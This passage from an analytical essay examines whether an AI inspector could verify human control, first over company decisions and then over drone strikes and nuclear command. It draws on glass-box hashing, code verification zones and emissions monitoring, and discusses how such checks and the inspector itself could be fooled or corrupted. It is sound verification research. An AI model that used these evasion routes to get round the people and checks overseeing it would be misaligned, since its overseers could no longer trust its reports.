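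Relying on an AI inspector could also make the people who are supposed to supervise it less able to do so. Mitchell and colleagues' concern about managers who approve an agent's work all day applies to auditors too. An auditor who has not examined raw files for three years may not notice when the inspector starts to misread them. Copies of one model will also tend to make the same mistake at every firm that uses it, whereas human inspectors are likely to make somewhat different ones.

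The best counterargument is that an AI inspector only reports, and people can still decide what to do about a "no". They may act on its report, as they leave a building when a smoke alarm sounds, but the inspector can't close a warehouse, spend money or punish anyone. The alternative may also be an unchecked promise that neither firm keeps, and even a moderately reliable AI inspector could leave people with more authority than that.

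That answer works only if people really decide how to respond, which the tests of effective control can help establish. The rival's executives should have time to consider a verdict, the authority to reject it, and some evidence that doesn't come from the inspector. If they just click "accept" every Friday, they are only formally approving the inspector's decisions. The neutral evaluators could add a few files with known violations to the weekly sample and see whether anyone notices if the inspector passes them.

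Evaluators could also redo part of the inspector's work. If the inspector had misjudged 5 percent of the files in its sample, evaluators who reread 60 files chosen at random from that sample would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake, provided they recognised it. This would take six hours, and would also keep the evaluators in practice and give them their own sense of what an honest file looks like.

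But the parties have to let somebody independent read those 60 files. A logistics firm could probably find a person both sides would accept. If the parties choose an AI inspector because they will not let any outside person see the evidence, nobody independent can check its judgment against the originals, and the objection is much harder to answer.

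## Inspecting weapons and command systems between states

A logistics firm might let a neutral person reread 60 of its files to check an AI inspector's work, but a state at war is very unlikely to let a foreigner watch the footage its officers saw before a strike. This reluctance makes weapons and command systems the hardest case for all six premises, although it also adds to the appeal of an inspector that can forget what it has read.

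### What states have promised

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They didn't define human control, and neither offered the other a way to check compliance. The statement also covers only the decision, so a president who ordered a launch because an AI warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles would arguably have kept the promise.

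States have discussed autonomous weapons in more detail. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by government experts meeting under a UN weapons convention, describes these weapons as able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The draft would permit many of them, subject to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Among other measures, it suggests that states limit the types of target, the area and duration of an operation, and the number of attacks.

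An inspector could check some of these limits. If a commander allowed ten attacks within a certain valley, the logs should show whether there were more. But states disagree about how much control the general requirement demands. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate argues that each state should choose its own specific forms of human control. A United Nations transcript also records Türkiye's view that the agreed text doesn't require constant direct control. One state could therefore have an officer approve every target while another let a drone search the valley alone, and both could say they complied. To satisfy the first premise, two rivals would need to promise something narrower, such as having a named officer authorise each strike.

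The December draft did not provide for outside inspection and left states to investigate possible violations through "effective internal mechanisms". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the experts' final version affirmed the need for human control but dropped references to explainability and traceability. The loss of traceability matters for inspection because an inspector has to link a strike to a person.

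On November 21, 2026, the convention's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The decision does not grant any inspection rights.

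Britain has since proposed a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Countries have yet to negotiate who would carry out the checks or what the inspectors could see.

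Arms control agreements often lack checks. AMC Insights finds no oversight for 40 percent of the weapons regulated by 128 agreements between 1817 and 2021. States regularly respect some unchecked rules anyway, including the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, as Gubrud and Altmann note in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). But armies probably gave up little by accepting those bans. Autonomy could be worth much more to them, because a machine can react in a fraction of a second, while a remote operator needs seconds to communicate and perhaps minutes to think. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Altmann argues that an army facing an equally capable enemy could lose its target or its own weapons because of this delay.

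### Why weapons are harder than company procedures

A remotely controlled drone may need a human only because its software requires one. It carries the same cameras, computer and missile whether an officer or the computer selects the target. Inspectors could verify a ban on all armed drones by looking for bomb bays and mounting points under the wings, but Altmann considers it too late for such a ban, since around 40 countries already own armed drones. Inspectors who read a drone's control software and found no autonomous mode would have little assurance that it would still lack one a week later, because its owner could upload a different version after they left.

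The logistics firm could change its software too, but it closes warehouses all year, so an inspector can regularly examine real decisions. A state, however, could keep an autonomous mode switched off until a war began. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case because an inspector has no recent uses to sample, and proof of a breach after a launch would come too late. The inspector would have to rely on exercises and on the design of the command system, which a nuclear state would be very reluctant to reveal.

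Records of conventional strikes are also highly sensitive. They can show how well a drone's cameras work, how quickly officers respond, and what the army knew about its enemy. A state may therefore face the most severe form of the trade-off between giving inspectors too little access and giving them too much.

### Inspecting the weapon and its code

CSET's *AI Verification* (Matthew Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes making inspection tolerable by limiting it to a weapon's critical subsystems. A drone, for example, has many subsystems, including navigation, fuel management and weapons release. States would open the critical ones to inspectors as "verification zones" and keep the others closed as "quarantine zones", which inspectors would assume contain AI.

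To check a drone that must not fire without a human, the inspector would open the weapons release subsystem and trace where its instructions come from. If any could come from a closed zone, the inspector cannot rule out AI control. If they all come from a transparent source that a person operates, the drone passes. A software checkpoint at the edge of the zone could block instructions from any other source, and its code might be short enough for a person to understand.

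If the inspector finds every connection, this can prove that only a human-operated console could order the drone to fire on the day of the inspection, but not that the person at the console chose the target. Mittelsteadt suggests a checkpoint that lets a harmless AI send targeting coordinates but blocks it from sending the command to fire. With that design, the drone's operator could be reduced to pressing a button. Many existing weapons would also need substantial redesign because their subsystems are interconnected.

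A less intrusive method is to look for AI chips. If the weapons release subsystem has none and isn't linked to any subsystem that does, AI probably doesn't control it. Mittelsteadt recommends this only as a first check, because ordinary processors can also run AI, especially in small drones. If a drone legitimately uses an AI chip for navigation, the inspector still has to establish that the chip can't control weapons release.

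Inspectors could check whether the software has changed since the inspection by keeping a hash of the approved code and comparing it with a new one later. Mittelsteadt imagines a device on the weapon that periodically broadcasts a fresh hash. A match would prove that the device had measured the approved code, but the owner might have it measure an untouched copy while different code ran the weapon. Another option is obfuscation, which scrambles code so that it still works but people can't understand it. Inspectors could then compare the scrambled versions directly. In 2021, however, the best obfuscation techniques took only about a day to crack.

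A sensor could instead monitor the drone while it runs. Electronic devices emit faint signals, known as Van Eck radiation, as they process code. The sensor would learn the normal patterns in the drone's radiation and alert inspectors when it detected unfamiliar ones. In research funded by the US military, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. An alert would show only that something had changed, so inspectors would have to return to find out what.

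Wear, power lines and radar jamming can also alter the emissions. If a sensor wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of drones each day, a fleet of 1,000 would produce about one false alarm a day, and probably more in a war, when jamming is common. The owner may also worry about what else the sensor picks up, since intelligence agencies study the same radiation to steal secrets. Mittelsteadt thinks the signals from a complex system would be too garbled to reveal its algorithms, but calls for more research on how much they disclose.

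### Sealed records of human control

Because an autonomous mode is easy to add later, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking each attack after it happens. They wrote their working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who favour a ban on autonomous weapons. Under their proposal, every use of force would need an accountable operator and an accountable commander, though one person could fill both roles. Each would hold a physical key that the weapon needs to operate.

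The control console would record the video and data shown to the operator, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. The state would keep this record. A "glass box" on the console, whose hardware and software anyone could examine, would store only a hash of the record and the time of the command. It would immediately send both to a second glass box on the weapon, which would separately note when the weapon fired. An international organisation would collect the hashes during inspections and could later demand the original records.

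If a record matches its hash, nobody has altered it since the glass box sealed it. The hash on the weapon also proves that the console and the weapon were in contact. Neither fact proves who gave the command, which Gubrud and Altmann accept is difficult to prove.

They expected a stolen database of these codes to reveal only gibberish, but the times would be readable, so a thief could see how many strikes each console had directed and when. The states could prevent this by sealing the times inside the records and having every console send a code each minute, whether or not anyone had fired.

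Altmann considers the extra cost negligible, since armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks and the hashing software is widely available. He also proposes that the organisation wait months, but not much longer than a year, before requesting a record, so that its contents can no longer affect the fighting. Researchers still need to build and test the complete system and study how a state might cheat.

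### Where an AI inspector would fit

An AI inspector could be most useful for shortening the wait before a state opens its strike records to inspection. The wait protects military information from the people who would read the records. If an AI inspector read them in a sealed environment and released only "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", a state might permit an inspection within days. The inspector could also compare thousands of strikes and notice, for example, that one officer had never refused a target.

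An AI inspector could also help with code by tracing every route through which an instruction might reach the trigger. It would add little at Mittelsteadt's checkpoint if a person can read the code there unaided. In a longer program, an AI system that can find a hidden autonomous mode could probably also find faults that an enemy could exploit, so the inspected state would want to keep the system's findings even more secret than the code.

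No published experiment appears to test AI systems on such records, so the third premise has even less support here than for companies. The fourth premise is also harder to satisfy, because both states have the means and motive to corrupt a model. Each may refuse the other's model for fear of secret training, and an open model that both accept may be weaker.

The two states would also have to agree on where to run the AI inspector. The inspected state would prefer its own building, but its rival might suspect tampering there. A neutral organisation could host the inspector, but spies would have good reason to target a site that held both armies' records. Each side may refuse to use the other's chips, which could contain a hidden transmitter. It may also refuse any network connection, which could leak footage or expose the system to attack. The safest arrangement might be an isolated machine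 under joint guard. Officers would bring in encrypted records and leave with a one-word verdict on paper.

People would still have to visit bases, collect the hashes and check that nobody had tampered with the glass boxes. On the sixth premise, the main advantage of an AI inspector is that a state might let it read material that no foreign officer may see, but then nobody independent could check its judgment.

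### One strike from sensor to verdict

Suppose two states agree that, before each drone strike, a named officer must watch the original video, choose the target and authorise the attack. They use glass boxes and an AI inspector to check compliance. In a border war, one of their drones destroys a lorry. The inspector's verdict on that strike could go wrong at every stage.

1. **Sensor, 14:02:10.** The drone films the lorry, and its software labels it a missile launcher. If the software has cropped out the refugees behind it, the sealed video will be as misleading as what the officer saw. The inspector may wrongly conclude that she had independent information.
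2. **Selection, 14:02:20.** The drone found six vehicles, but the console shows only one. The officer can accept or reject it, so the record looks like a human choice even though software did most of the choosing. Gubrud and Altmann raise a similar doubt about whether an operator who just says "Go" to the only target on offer has selected it.
3. **Authorisation, 14:02:50.** The officer's key is in the console and a hand presses the button. Somebody could have borrowed the key, or software could have sent the command and generated the video of the hand. The hash would then protect a forgery.
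4. **Transmission, 14:02:51.** The console sends the command and the hash to the drone. If jamming blocks the hash but not the command, an authorised strike will look unauthorised.
5. **Firing, 14:02:53.** If the drone's clock is four seconds slow, its glass box will record 14:02:49, one second before the authorisation. The inspector could wrongly report a breach. But correct times don't prove compliance either, because an autonomous drone could wait for any authorisation and then attack a different vehicle. The inspector needs to compare the authorised target with the place the missile hit.
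6. **Disclosure, three months later.** The rival challenges the strike and the state produces a record that matches the hash. Had the state said that a bombardment destroyed the record, the inspector could not have told an honest loss from a convenient one.
7. **Verdict.** The inspector sees that the officer took 30 seconds. It might mistake an experienced officer's quick judgment for a reflex, or a reflex for judgment. It might also answer "yes" because somebody authorised the strike, without considering whether she had effective control.

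Nobody can recover the glass box from a drone that destroys itself when it attacks. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the console just before the attack, but this would leave no record of the drone's final moments.

In one respect, a strike is easier to trace than a warehouse closure ordered by phone. The attacked state knows where missiles landed, so it has a list of strikes that the attacker doesn't control and can challenge any strike that lacks a record. But it may not know which weapon hit it or whether a person was flying the aircraft, and its list wouldn't include strikes on anyone else.

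The pace of an attack can also provide evidence. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that seem too fast for people, and for swarms that would have needed an unrealistic number of operators. If four officers held keys and their drones made 60 strikes in ten minutes, the officers had at most 40 seconds per strike on average. If the agreement required two minutes of review for each strike, no more than 20 of them could have complied.

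### Whether partial evidence is enough

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Altmann quotes, judged arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". A dispute over Libya illustrates one difficulty, which is that knowing what a weapon can do doesn't establish how it was used. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, a UN report in March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers there. The head of Türkiye's defence industries denied that anyone had used the drone that way but acknowledged that Turkish systems could do so.

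Sceptics can also object that evidence may come too late. Mittelsteadt quotes a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, that verification should detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". A record opened a year after a strike may fail that test, because the war could be over. A state that fears defeat also has less reason to care about being caught later. In the repeated game between the two logistics firms, the required chance of detection rises from about 11 to 67 percent a year if δ, the weight on next year's earnings, falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and even certain detection isn't enough if δ is below 0.5.

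Politics can make the remaining uncertainty more damaging. Ratifying a treaty in the United States takes a two-thirds Senate vote, and War on the Rocks warns that domestic opponents can use any doubt to demand more assurance. Altmann adds that states have sometimes cited alleged problems with verification to avoid arguing openly against arms control.

Mittelsteadt accepts that a state with enough will and resources could evade his checks, but argues that not knowing whether it would be caught can still discourage it from cheating. A cheating state might have to alter code without changing its hash or its emissions, forge video as it is recorded, and keep the officers involved quiet. Gubrud and Altmann expect powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing, which would be difficult to hide. That argument is weaker if developers can do much of the testing in simulation, and weaker still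 for small drones.

Regular sampling can make cheating risky even when the inspector misses many violations. Suppose that 2 percent of recorded strikes break the agreement, and each month the inspector examines 20 records at random and recognises half of the violations it sees. It has an 18 percent chance of exposing at least one violation in a month, and a 91 percent chance over a year. But if it also wrongly flags 0.5 percent of compliant strikes, it has a 70 percent chance of accusing a fully compliant state at least once in that year. The states would need a second review before either treated a flag as a breach, particularly if the accusing state might retaliate by removing its own officers from strike decisions.

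This reply works best for promises about many small decisions. It does little for the promise that Biden and Xi made, where one violation could be catastrophic and there is no comparable set of decisions to sample. For drone strikes, states could begin before they agree on a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary hold the hashes of their records. A state accused of letting a drone choose its own targets could then release the record of that attack, and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had changed it since.
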